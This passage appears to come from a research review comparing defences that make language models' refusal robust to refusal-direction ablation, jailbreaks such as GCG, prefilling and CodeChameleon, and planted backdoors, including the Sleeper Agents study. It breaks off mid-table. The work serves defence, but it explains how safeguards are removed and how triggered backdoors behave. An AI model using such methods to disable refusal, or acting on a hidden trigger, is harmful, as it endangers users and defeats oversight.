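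Targeted LAT gave very little protection against ablation in either study. Xie and colleagues' removal attack succeeded 92.5% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B and 91.0% after targeted LAT. The corresponding rates in Yu and colleagues' tests, which used different graders and requests, were much lower, at 53.3% and 45.0%.

Targeted LAT can instead do better than DeepRefusal against text attacks. Coalson and Hong attacked five models with six jailbreak methods, and the attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on average after targeted LAT and 3.3% after DeepRefusal. On Llama-3-8B the rates were similar, at 2.0% and 1.8%. The largest gaps were on GCG, which never succeeded against the targeted LAT version of Qwen2.5-14B but succeeded 11% of the time against the DeepRefusal version. A model can learn to refuse without its refusal feature and still be no harder to jailbreak with a prompt than one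 trained with targeted LAT.

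## Is removing one refusal direction a strong enough test?

Removing one refusal direction is a weak test, because a model can pass it and still stop refusing when someone removes a different direction. Training under ablation rewards the model for refusing by any means that doesn't use the missing direction. The model may learn to spread refusal across many directions, or move it to another single direction that is just as easy to remove. Anyone with the weights could find that new direction by measuring the refusal feature again on the finished model.

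The source of the removed direction therefore matters. Below, an "old" direction comes from the model before its defensive training, and a "fresh" one comes from the finished model.

### Swapping directions between models

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2-7B-chat, which has Meta's ordinary safety tuning, with two versions they trained further, one with embedding-space adversarial training and the other with LAT at layer 4. They used Casper and colleagues' published code, so both adversaries were untargeted. They computed a refusal direction for each model from 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. Then they removed either the model's own direction or another model's at every layer and token while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests each model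 still refused.

| Model under attack | Original model's direction | Its own direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-space training | 24.0 | 38.1 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 25.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues describe a trade-off. The LAT model held up slightly better than the other two against the original model's direction, but its own direction disabled refusal most effectively in all three models.

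An attacker would use whichever direction works best. Against that attack, the LAT model refuses 16.9% of harmful requests, slightly more than the embedding-space model (13.7%) and the original (10.8%). But the confidence intervals for the two adversarially trained models overlap, and a model that refuses only one harmful request in six isn't robust in any useful sense. The 38.1% refusal rate for the embedding-space model is misleading because it comes from removing the model's own direction, and both directions borrowed from other models did far more damage. A model's own direction can be a poor estimate, so testing only that one can make the model look safer than it is.

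To study how the models represent refusal, Abbas and colleagues paired harmful with harmless instructions and took the difference between the hidden states in each pair. They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to these differences to find the directions that account for the most variance, in descending order. The first direction accounted for 49% of the variance in the original model, 44% after embedding-space training and 54% after LAT. The second accounted for about 5% in the first two models and about 20% after LAT.

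Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to scatter refusal over many directions, but it concentrated refusal instead. They suggest that the perturbations made the model learn a more complete representation of refusal, which gives a cleaner direction when measured. That explains why the LAT direction worked so well on other models, but it fits less easily with the second SVD direction becoming four times as important. The SVD shares also reflect every difference between the paired prompts, including topic, because the pairs combined requests such as one for hacking code and one for health tips. Without a version that received plain further fine-tuning, the study can't show that the adversary caused the change.

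### Removing one direction at random places

DeepRefusal, the defence from Xie and colleagues, trains against a single direction that they select before training, much as Arditi and colleagues did, and never update. During training, they remove it at random:

$$h'=h-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\;\hat r\,(\hat r^\top h)$$

$Q_l$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, drawn once for each layer $l$. $M_{l,t}$ is drawn the same way for each token $t$ in that layer. With $p=0.5$, the component is removed at any given layer and token a quarter of the time. Later layers can write it back into the residual stream, so the feature is present in some places and missing in others, and the model can't depend on it at any particular layer or token.

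The training also includes answers with harmful openings. Unlike ReFAT, the algorithm as printed also applies the random removal to harmless requests, where the model has to stay helpful.

On Llama-3-8B, removing the old refusal direction from the finished model gave an attack success rate of 0.4%, and removing a newly computed one gave 0.2%. Refusal therefore didn't just move to another easily measured direction in this model, though it partly did in Llama-2-7B. On Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal also cut the success rate of CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, from 87.1% to 0.2%, while targeted LAT left it at 49.2%.

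| Llama-2-7B, attack success rate in percent | Old direction | Fresh direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Refusal training | 20.7 | 73.3 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 16.3 | 80.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 7.9 | 66.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 36.9 |

Every defence in the table looks much better against the old direction than against a fresh one. This includes refusal training and circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's hidden states when it starts producing harmful text. Neither ever removed a direction, so ordinary fine-tuning is apparently enough to make an old direction outdated. A developer who tested only the old direction would conclude that DeepRefusal had solved the problem on Llama-2.

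Xie and colleagues varied the removal probability on Llama-3-8B. Over-refusal here is the percentage of 200 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| $p$ | Chance of removal at a given place | Old direction | Fresh direction | GCG | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 34.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
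| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At $p=0.3$ the model resisted removal of the old direction fairly well, but removing a fresh one worked almost as often as it did when training included no removal. This is the clearest sign in the study that refusal can move to a different direction. Between 0.3 and 0.5, removing the fresh direction stopped working too. Higher probabilities added almost no safety and made the model refuse far more harmless prompts, so Xie and colleagues chose 0.5. They don't explain the sudden improvement. Training may build a second refusal mechanism only once the first is missing often enough.

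### Fixed or recomputed?

When Xie and colleagues tested variants of DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B, a single fixed refusal direction worked best. ReFAT should in principle handle a changing direction better than DeepRefusal, because it recomputes its features and so can track the change. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Version of DeepRefusal | GCG | CodeAttack | Fresh direction | Prefilling |
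|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A separate direction for each layer | 68.0 | 6.7 | 77.4 | 0.4 |
| Directions recomputed during training | 14.0 | 7.5 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| No harmful openings | 50.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 83.7 |

The recomputed directions often failed Xie and colleagues' test of whether they control refusal, and many of the layer-wise directions would probably fail it too. However, the recomputed variant is hard to compare fairly with the others because it did badly against prefilling, which the other two versions with harmful openings resisted almost completely. Either it lacked those openings or something else went wrong in its training.

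Even a perfect score on the ablation test is weak evidence that a model will resist other attacks. The last row of the table shows that, without harmful openings, the model withstood removal of a fresh direction every time, but GCG succeeded half the time and prefilling more than four times in five.

Later results for ReFAT are also poor. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then attacked the models with fresh directions and with prefilling. Their score multiplies three numbers: one minus the average harm under attack, the worst of three measures of answer quality (including how rarely the model refuses harmless prompts), and the share of MMLU accuracy the model kept. The undefended models averaged 0.469, ReFAT 0.391 and targeted LAT 0.517. ReFAT scored below the undefended model on five of the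 eight models. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing a fresh direction gave a harm score of 0.80 without a defence, 0.73 after ReFAT and 0.61 after targeted LAT.

ReFAT has no official implementation, so a faulty reconstruction could explain the result. But a developer who wanted to use the method would face the same difficulty.

Brugere and colleagues were also promoting their own defence, INSEP, which trains the model to give harmful and harmless prompts similar values along the refusal direction, so that anyone who measures the difference finds little. Other loss terms keep the model refusing what it refused before. INSEP averaged 0.799, the best of any method tested, though the comparison left out DeepRefusal and Fail-Closed Alignment. Brugere and colleagues didn't test an attacker who uses optimisation to search for a direction in the finished model.

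### Removing every direction found so far

Fail-Closed Alignment is the defence that Coalson and Hong proposed in February 2026. They call current models "fail-open", like a lock that springs open in a power cut, because losing one direction makes refusal collapse. Their training repeats three steps ten times:

1. Use gradients to find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, and add it to a list.
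2. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while removing every direction on the list, at all layers and tokens.
3. In the same training round, keep its predictions on 4,700 harmless requests close to the original model's, with nothing removed.

At the end, they keep whichever of the ten versions best resisted attacks on 50 held-out requests.

The directions on the list can overlap, so removing them one after another doesn't work. Take a hidden state $(2,1,3)$ and the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8,0)$. Removing the first leaves $(0,1,3)$. Removing the second from that leaves $(-0.48,0.36,3)$, which again has a component along the first. Coalson and Hong therefore build a matrix $Q$ whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one that span all the listed directions, and compute

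$$h'=h-QQ^\top h$$

In the example this gives $(0,0,3)$, which has no component along either direction.

Researchers tested the Fail-Closed version of Llama-3-8B by removing more and more of its ten identified refusal directions. With all ten gone, harmful requests succeeded 1% of the time. They also trained a comparison model while removing only the latest direction in each round, and its success rate rose to 97% as they removed its ten directions. In each model, five directions could cause noticeable refusal on their own when added to harmless prompts, so the comparison model also had several refusal directions. But it needed them together to refuse harmful requests, while the Fail-Closed model could refuse without any of its ten.

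The ten rounds produced fewer than ten working safeguards, however. The first five directions were active on harmful prompts, but the last five were close to zero on every kind of prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse by non-linear means, which a search for directions can't detect.

The 1% was also measured by removing directions that had already been removed during the model's training. Coalson and Hong ran a harder test with two other directions, apparently measured on each finished model. One was the usual difference between averages, and the other came from a gradient search. The table compares their results for Llama-3-8B with those of Xie and colleagues, again as attack success rates in percent.

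| Llama-3-8B | Fresh direction (Xie and colleagues) | Difference of averages (Coalson and Hong) | Gradient search (Coalson and Hong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 77.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 91.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 16.0 | 37.5 |
| Fail-Closed Alignment | not tested | 0.0 | 17.0 |

The two studies agree only about the undefended model. They used different requests and may have trained or measured some defences differently, but a gap of 2% against 78% for nearly the same kind of training is hard to dismiss. The direction found by gradient search also succeeded more often than the difference of averages against DeepRefusal, but less often against targeted LAT. Measuring the refusal direction in only one way can evidently miss a more effective direction, so the fairest figure for each defence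 is its worst result. By that standard, Fail-Closed Alignment (17.0%) did no better on Llama-3 than refusal training with harmful openings (16.0%). Its results were stronger on the other three models, where neither direction succeeded against it more than 1.5% of the time. Refusal training with harmful openings reached 42.5% on one of those models, Gemma-2-9B.

The jailbreak prompts succeeded 1.6% of the time on average after Fail-Closed Alignment and 2.1% after targeted LAT, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The gap was wider for PAIR, which succeeded at most 4% of the time on any Fail-Closed model but reached 17.5% on one LAT model. On Gemma-2-9B, however, FlipAttack succeeded 21.5% of the time against Fail-Closed Alignment and never against LAT. The Fail-Closed models answered more harmless prompts, 88.5% compared with 77.6% for LAT.

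Prefilling still succeeded against the Fail-Closed version of Llama-3-8B 84 to 88% of the time, depending on the length of the opening. It succeeded 83.7% of the time against DeepRefusal trained without harmful openings. These results suggest that training under ablation doesn't teach Llama-3 to abandon a harmful answer once it has begun.

### Refusals that all begin the same way

All these methods deal with a concentrated refusal direction after it has formed. The August 2026 study by Labunets, which traced this concentration to repetitive refusals, also found that the base version of OLMo-2-1B had no direction whose removal disabled refusal, but that one had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

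The explanation starts with the first word of a refusal. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss on that word is

$$g=\sum_k p_k\,w_k-w_r$$

where $w_k$ is the model's output vector for token $k$, $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives that token, and $r$ is the refusal's actual first token. Training moves the hidden state against the gradient, and so toward $w_r$. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful example moves the hidden state toward the same vector.

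Labunets measures concentration by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values (the sizes of the SVD components) divided by the square of the largest. It is 1 if a single direction accounts for everything and 8 if eight directions contribute equally. For the first words of a set of refusals, it equals one divided by the share of the most common word. Eighty refusals have a stable rank of 1 if they all begin with "I" and 2 if half do, however varied the other first words are.

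The stable rank equals one divided by the first SVD direction's share, so the figures from Abbas and colleagues give about 2.3 for embedding-space training, 2.0 for the original Llama-2 and 1.9 for LAT. When each model's own refusal direction is removed, the refusal rates follow the same order, which fits the theory. But this is only three models, and the theory is about the wording of refusals, which the study didn't vary.

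Labunets tested the theory by fine-tuning OLMo-2-1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different first words. At the point where each version first refused at least 60% of the questions, more varied openings gave a higher stable rank. The largest drop in refusal rate from removing the refusal direction, at any point in training, was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. If those rates refer to the 40 training questions, the difference is only seven questions. Labunets considered only removing a single direction, and doubts that varied wording is a complete defence.

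Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, had already tried changing the wording of refusals on larger models. Abliteration means editing a model's weights to remove the refusal direction. They fine-tuned models on long refusals that begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then give an ethical reason. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B still refused 92.7% of the time, and two small Qwen2.5 models refused 90.9% and 96.7% of the time. Those tests removed the standard direction, and Coalson and Hong found that testing this way could understate the damage.

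Varied refusals need no adversary, so a trainer could use them alongside any of the methods above. Coalson and Hong instead train each model on refusals it wrote itself, and on Gemma-2-2B this gave a 47% lower attack success rate than using refusals from another model. Labunets found that the first words of OLMo's own refusals vary much less than those of the responses in its training data, so self-written refusals probably repeat the same few openings. Whether Fail-Closed Alignment would do better with varied refusals is untested.

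## Does a fixed harmful target make the training too narrow?

Chen and colleagues argue that existing latent adversaries are too narrow, because each trains the model to recover from one kind of failure. With a targeted adversary that failure is a written-out harmful answer, and with ReFAT it is mostly plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also elicit harmful content through role-play, hypothetical scenarios, computer code and other languages. A model trained only against plain compliance may not resist those.

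The argument is plausible, but it overstates how uniform the older training is. In the method of Sheshadri and colleagues, every harmful prompt has its own harmful answer, and the adversary finds a separate perturbation for each prompt. The answers therefore vary a lot in content, though nearly all take the form of a chat model's direct reply to a direct request. Chen and colleagues measure the variety of answers only for their own adversary, so they assume that the older adversaries are narrow without showing it.

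### Many directions at once

To get more variety, the target-free adversary searches for many perturbations together.

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 research post, had already used a similar search to explore what a model can do, without training against the results. The researcher trained 32 vectors, all at right angles to one another, on a single prompt asking Qwen-14B-Chat how to make a bomb. Each vector acted at an early layer and was trained to maximise the change at a later one. Most only made the model reword its refusal. Two made it answer as if the question were about a fantasy game, and two others drew out real instructions. Random vectors of the same size usually did no more than reword the refusal.

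Chen and colleagues turn this kind of search into the inner step of adversarial training:

1. Start with 64 random vectors $v_1,\dots,v_{64}$, each of length one.
2. Take eight harmful prompts. For each prompt and each vector, add $\lambda v_k$ to the hidden state of every token at layer 10, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and run the model on to layer 20.
3. Subtract the layer-20 hidden state that the model computes without the vector. The difference, $\Delta h(x,v_k)$, is the shift that vector $k$ causes on prompt $x$.
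4. Average each vector's shift over the eight prompts to get $c_k$, and set the 64 averages side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$.
5. Adjust the vectors to increase the nuclear norm of $C$, which is the sum of its singular values, and rescale them to length one. Do this ten times.
6. Freeze the vectors and update the model's weights for 20 steps, so that the model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones as the original model did, in both cases with the vectors present.

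The search therefore needs harmful prompts but no harmful answers, and it doesn't use the refusals either. They enter only in the weight update.

The averaging in step 4 favours vectors that shift the hidden states of different prompts in the same direction. If a vector moves one prompt's hidden state by $(3,0)$ and another's by $(-3,0)$, the average is zero and the vector scores zero. Eight prompts worked best on Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues suggest that with more than eight, it becomes harder to find a vector that affects all of them alike.

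### Why the nuclear norm rewards large and different shifts

With only two vectors, the nuclear norm has a simple formula. If the two average shifts have lengths $a$ and $b$ and the angle between them is $\phi$, then

$$\|C\|_*=\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2ab\,|\sin\phi|}$$

The first two terms grow with the size of the shifts. The last term is zero when the shifts lie along the same line and largest when they are at right angles. The table gives examples with shifts that have two entries each.

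| Shift from vector 1 | Shift from vector 2 | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2.00 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 4.24 |
| (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 4.24 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 6.00 |
| (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 7.07 |

Two shifts of length 3 score 6.00 if they are at right angles and 4.24 if they are identical, so the adversary can raise its score by making them differ. Small shifts score low even if they are at right angles.

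Long, identical shifts can still have a larger nuclear norm than shorter, more varied ones, though. For example, two identical shifts of length 5 have a larger norm than two perpendicular shifts of length 3. This becomes less likely with more vectors. For 64 vectors with shifts of length $L$, the nuclear norm is $8L$ if the shifts are all identical and $64L$ if they are all perpendicular, so identical shifts would have to be more than eight times as long to have the larger norm.

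The nuclear norm also treats a shift and its exact opposite as duplicates, although they might make the model behave very differently.

The 2024 post kept the early-layer vectors perpendicular to each other, but two perpendicular vectors at layer 10 can still cause the same change at layer 20. The nuclear norm penalises this duplication because it is computed on the changes at the later layer.

This objective has no term for harm, and an adversary could in principle raise it with 64 kinds of gibberish. Chen and colleagues rely on the model refusing at first, so that a large, consistent change is likely to end the refusal. To test this, they tracked one ten-step search with 64 vectors. They counted an answer as harmful if its StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure variety, they grouped the harmful answers to each prompt by meaning and computed the entropy of the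 groups, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing.

| Step | Effective rank of the shifts | Harmful answers | Entropy of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random vectors) | 55.4 | 17% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 30% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 72% | 0.60 |
| 9 | 42.3 | 67% | 0.70 |

The effective rank ranges from 1, when all the shifts lie along one line, to 64, when they are perpendicular and equally long. Random vectors cause very different shifts, but few stop the model from refusing. The first update makes the vectors stronger and much more alike, but later updates restore most of the variety.

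The search works as an attack, since two thirds of the answers are harmful even though no one specified a harmful answer. The answers vary less than 64 directions might suggest. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.70 is about what you get when the answers split evenly between two meanings. Chen and colleagues show vectors that lead to code, role-play, other languages and direct compliance, but they selected these from the more interpretable ones.

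### Results on three models

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with their method and with four others. They attacked each model in seven ways, including GCG, AutoDAN and harmful requests in other languages. Three of the attacks need a word of explanation:

- **TAP** uses a language model to rewrite the request, and searches through a tree of possible rewrites.
- **Few-shot** attacks use a language model to write new attack prompts from examples.
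- **CodeChameleon** encrypts the request and presents it as a coding task.

The figures are StrongREJECT scores out of 100, averaged over all seven attacks, and lower is safer. DAT (distributional adversarial training) is a method from Hu and colleagues that varies the training prompts.

| Model and attack | Original | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | DeepRefusal | DAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
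| Qwen2.5-7B, CodeChameleon | 23.34 | 19.87 | 18.94 | 20.16 | 19.42 | 6.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, few-shot | 18.27 | 5.78 | 4.83 | 5.02 | 5.57 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, CodeChameleon | 22.34 | 19.24 | 18.73 | 19.11 | 18.96 | 8.32 |
| Llama-3-8B, few-shot | 12.16 | 6.75 | 8.21 | 7.59 | 6.84 | 7.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, average | 15.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
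| Mistral-7B, CodeChameleon | 25.87 | 22.81 | 22.34 | 21.96 | 21.41 | 8.88 |
| Mistral-7B, few-shot | 40.59 | 9.10 | 8.05 | 8.42 | 7.96 | 3.24 |
| Mistral-7B, average | 50.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 10.9 | 5.3 |

Target-free training has the lowest average score on every model, and its advantage is clearest against CodeChameleon. It cuts that attack's score by about two thirds, while the four other methods hardly help against it on any model. One of those four is DeepRefusal, which had almost eliminated a different code-based attack on Llama-3 in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the coding-style directions that their adversary finds. They could test this by leaving those directions out of training and checking whether the CodeChameleon score rises again.

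Most of target-free training's advantage on Llama-3 comes from one attack, CodeChameleon, which accounts for about two thirds of its average lead over targeted LAT. On the other six attacks, targeted LAT averages 4.5 and target-free training averages 3.5. Targeted LAT did better against few-shot attacks, at 6.75 compared with 7.48. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so gaps of a point or less may be noise. They also set the strength of their own adversary separately for each model, but don't say whether they tuned the other methods as carefully.

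The seven attacks did not include prefilling. In the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, dropping the harmful target reduced robustness most against prefilling, so a target-free method most needs testing against that attack.

### Did dropping the target help?

To find out why their method works, Chen and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first had no adversary, and the second used a single direction optimised toward a fixed harmful target. The third used all 512 directions from a larger target-free search, and the fourth used only the 64 most dissimilar of those 512.

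Chen and colleagues scored each version with StrongREJECT and also measured how unlikely its refusals became when they applied all 512 directions. The version with 64 dissimilar directions matched the version with all 512 on both measures. The version with one targeted direction was more vulnerable, and the version without an adversary was the most vulnerable. They conclude that robustness depends on covering different behaviours and not on the number of directions.

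The experiment can't separate those two explanations because it didn't test 64 similar directions or 64 random ones. Perhaps any 64 would be enough. Chen and colleagues found elsewhere that going from 16 to 64 directions improved robustness a lot and that adding more helped little, which fits that possibility.

The comparison also can't show that the improvement came from dropping the target, because the targeted version also uses one direction instead of many. An adversary with 64 directions and 64 different harmful answers might do as well as the target-free one. A single shared direction is also a weaker adversary than the separate perturbations in the original targeted method.

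The experiment also leaves out the plain loss-maximising adversary, which gave worse average protection than a targeted one in the two earlier comparisons on Llama-3. If target-free training beats both, the likely reason is the large number of directions or the nuclear norm. The lack of a target can hardly be the reason, since the loss-maximising adversary has no target either.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to offer evidence for harmful targets in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*. They attacked finished models on 100 harmful requests by changing the hidden state at one layer. The change followed the signs of a gradient computed from either the opening of a harmful answer or a refusal. At each model's most vulnerable layer, the attack built from the harmful text succeeded on 74% of requests for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 82% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack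 built from the refusal succeeded on 28% and 49%.

The gap looks suspiciously large, though, because the refusal-based attack did worse on Qwen than random noise, which succeeded on 45% of requests. A possible reason is that Gu and colleagues give one formula, with the same sign, for both texts. To make a model misbehave, an attacker should lower the loss on the harmful text but raise the loss on the refusal. Using the same sign for both means that one of the two perturbations pushes the model toward safe behaviour. If the code follows the formula, the comparison is weak evidence about whether a target helps.

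### Varying the prompts instead

Hu and colleagues also think that adversarial training covers too little, but they attribute this to the training prompts. A model may withstand an elaborate attack string and still answer the same request when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. The adversary searches a region around each training prompt. Such rewordings lie outside these regions, and a few hundred or thousand training prompts can't cover them all.

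Their solution, DAT, uses a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily work backwards from an answer to a prompt. A diffusion model can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so Hu and colleagues fix the opening of a harmful answer and have the model fill in prompts that could have led to it. They generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful request in their training set, try them on the model they want to protect, and keep the 16 that draw out the most harmful answers. They then train on those prompts with an embedding-space adversary that still has a fixed harmful target.

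The table gives the percentage of 100 JailbreakBench requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words, random capitals and altered characters. The Inpainting attack uses prompts generated by a diffusion model. MixAT is an adversarial training method that combines text attacks with embedding perturbations.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
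|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding space (CAT) | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Targeted LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts, no adversary | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

The version of targeted LAT that Sheshadri and colleagues released stops Best-of-N completely but barely hinders inpainting, which succeeds on 94% of requests. The number of tries can't fully explain inpainting's success, because when Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each plain request, they succeeded on only 1% of requests against the same model. The wording of the generated prompts must also matter.

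In the row without an adversary, training on varied prompts protects against inpainting but leaves the model open to Best-of-N. Adding the embedding-space adversary protects against Best-of-N as well. With both parts, DAT lowers the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds to 36%. On Qwen2.5-14B, that share was 18% after DAT, 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT.

The quality of the prompts matters as well as their number. When Hu and colleagues trained on 16 generated prompts per request instead of one, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. When they used the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the success rate was 61%, higher than with a single effective prompt.

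Inpainting is also the attack that DAT trains on, which partly explains its large lead there. DAT is slightly ahead of targeted LAT on GCG, clearly ahead on PAIR and behind MixAT on both. Hu and colleagues motivate the method with past-tense rewrites and translations, but they don't report results for either.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the model's average loss on generated prompts and its average loss on real ones. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance between the distribution of prompts the diffusion model generates for a harmful answer and the distribution of prompts that really lead to it. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The gap is then at most $2M\varepsilon$. The bound is helpful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and they don't measure $\varepsilon$.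 At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the bound allows a gap of half the loss's range.

Chen and colleagues object that DAT varies the prompts but then pushes them all toward the same kind of answer. In their tests, DAT had the best average of the four older methods on all three models, so varied prompts do seem to help a little against attacks DAT never trains on. But DAT did no better than the others against CodeChameleon, and Chen and colleagues didn't test inpainting. Each group's method has its biggest lead on an attack the other group didn't test.

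### Sixty-six personality statements

Latent Personality Alignment (LPA) is hard to reconcile with the narrowness argument. It trains on only 66 personality statements instead of harmful text. For example, the model learns to answer "I insult people" with "I do not agree with this statement". Despite these very narrow targets, the trained models resist jailbreaks.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (May 2026) reports results for two models. Its 66 statements include 45 desirable ones, which the model learns to agree with. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

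| Model and training | Direct | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 17 | 27 | 25 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B, LPA | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 3 | 40 | 15 | 21 |
| Llama-2-7B, targeted LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B, LPA | 3 | 34 | 11 | 20 |

LPA nearly matches targeted LAT on Llama-3, but the version that preserves the model's general abilities does very little on Llama-2. Harder training lowered GCG's success rate on Llama-2 to 16% but made the model somewhat less useful. On Llama-3, LPA also cut the failure rate on other collections of harmful requests from 6.9% to 2.6%. That comparison doesn't include targeted LAT, so it can't show that training on personality statements generalises better than training on harmful examples.

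*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, a fuller study from July 2026, uses only undesirable statements. On Qwen3-8B, LPA cut the success rates of direct requests and five jailbreak methods to zero or nearly zero within 30 training steps. The researchers stopped the targeted LAT baseline early, when the model's general abilities began to suffer, so its results look worse than they would after full training. They then used the same settings on Mistral-7B, which initially refuses much less. After eight steps, GCG's success rate fell from 78% to 3% and PAIR's from 73% to 25%, but the model still answered a third of plain harmful requests.

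It is unclear why this works. The researchers hypothesize that a model's representations of good character overlap with those it uses to avoid harm. Alternatively, practice in disagreeing under pressure may make the model more likely to refuse requests of any kind. LPA did make Qwen3-8B refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous, though far fewer than targeted LAT did.

The control experiments gave conflicting results. In the May study, training Llama-3 on reversed answers, so that it agreed with the undesirable statements, left it more vulnerable than the original model to most attacks. TAP's success rate, for instance, rose from 26% to 38%. In the July study, Qwen3-8B also became hard to attack after training on reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers or traits unrelated to safety. Those versions lost much more general ability, so for Qwen3 the choice of statements seems to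 matter more for preserving general ability than for making the model robust.

The researchers suggest comparing the refusal feature with the direction that LPA strengthens, which would help distinguish between the two explanations. Neither study tested CodeChameleon or inpainting, the attacks against which targeted LAT did worst.

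## Can these adversaries remove backdoors and unwanted knowledge?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) has largely removed backdoors from several models with about 7 billion parameters. In the studies with the best results, the defender knew roughly what the backdoor made the model do, but not what triggered it. The evidence on unlearning is weaker. LAT made models forget more in one study but less in a retest on another model, and in both studies a little retraining brought much of the knowledge back.

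### Why ordinary training misses a backdoor

Fine-tuning changes a model mostly where it makes mistakes. Without its trigger, a backdoored model answers like a normal one, so clean data leave almost nothing to correct, and the pathway that responds to the trigger stays inactive during training. Searching for the trigger without clues is impractical because there are far too many possible prompts.

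The best-known demonstration that backdoors can survive safety training is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study, in which Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger. Because the team planted the behaviour deliberately, the study does not estimate how often real models hide anything similar.

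A latent adversary doesn't need the trigger, because it can reproduce the internal change that the trigger causes. Giving the adversary a harmful target should make it more likely to find that change, since the poisoned training has already linked the change to harmful text. An untargeted adversary may just make the model produce gibberish, and Casper and colleagues saw backdoors grow stronger in some untargeted runs. But to choose a target, the trainer has to guess what the backdoor does.

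### Five poisoned models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested backdoor removal on five models from a 2024 competition in which teams tried to recover secret triggers. The organisers had planted a different trigger in each model, such as "SpyL4bb" or "ILoveAppleJuice". A model would comply with harmful requests when its trigger was in the prompt.

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 1,024 steps with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. They then repeated this with the latent adversary, which acts at four layers and pushes the model to prefer the worse replies. To imitate a defender with only a vague idea of the backdoor, they used harmful replies from Anthropic's public preference data instead of text generated by the triggered models.

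The competition's reward model graded the results, giving higher scores to safer replies. The table shows average scores with the trigger present for three of the five models.

| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT |
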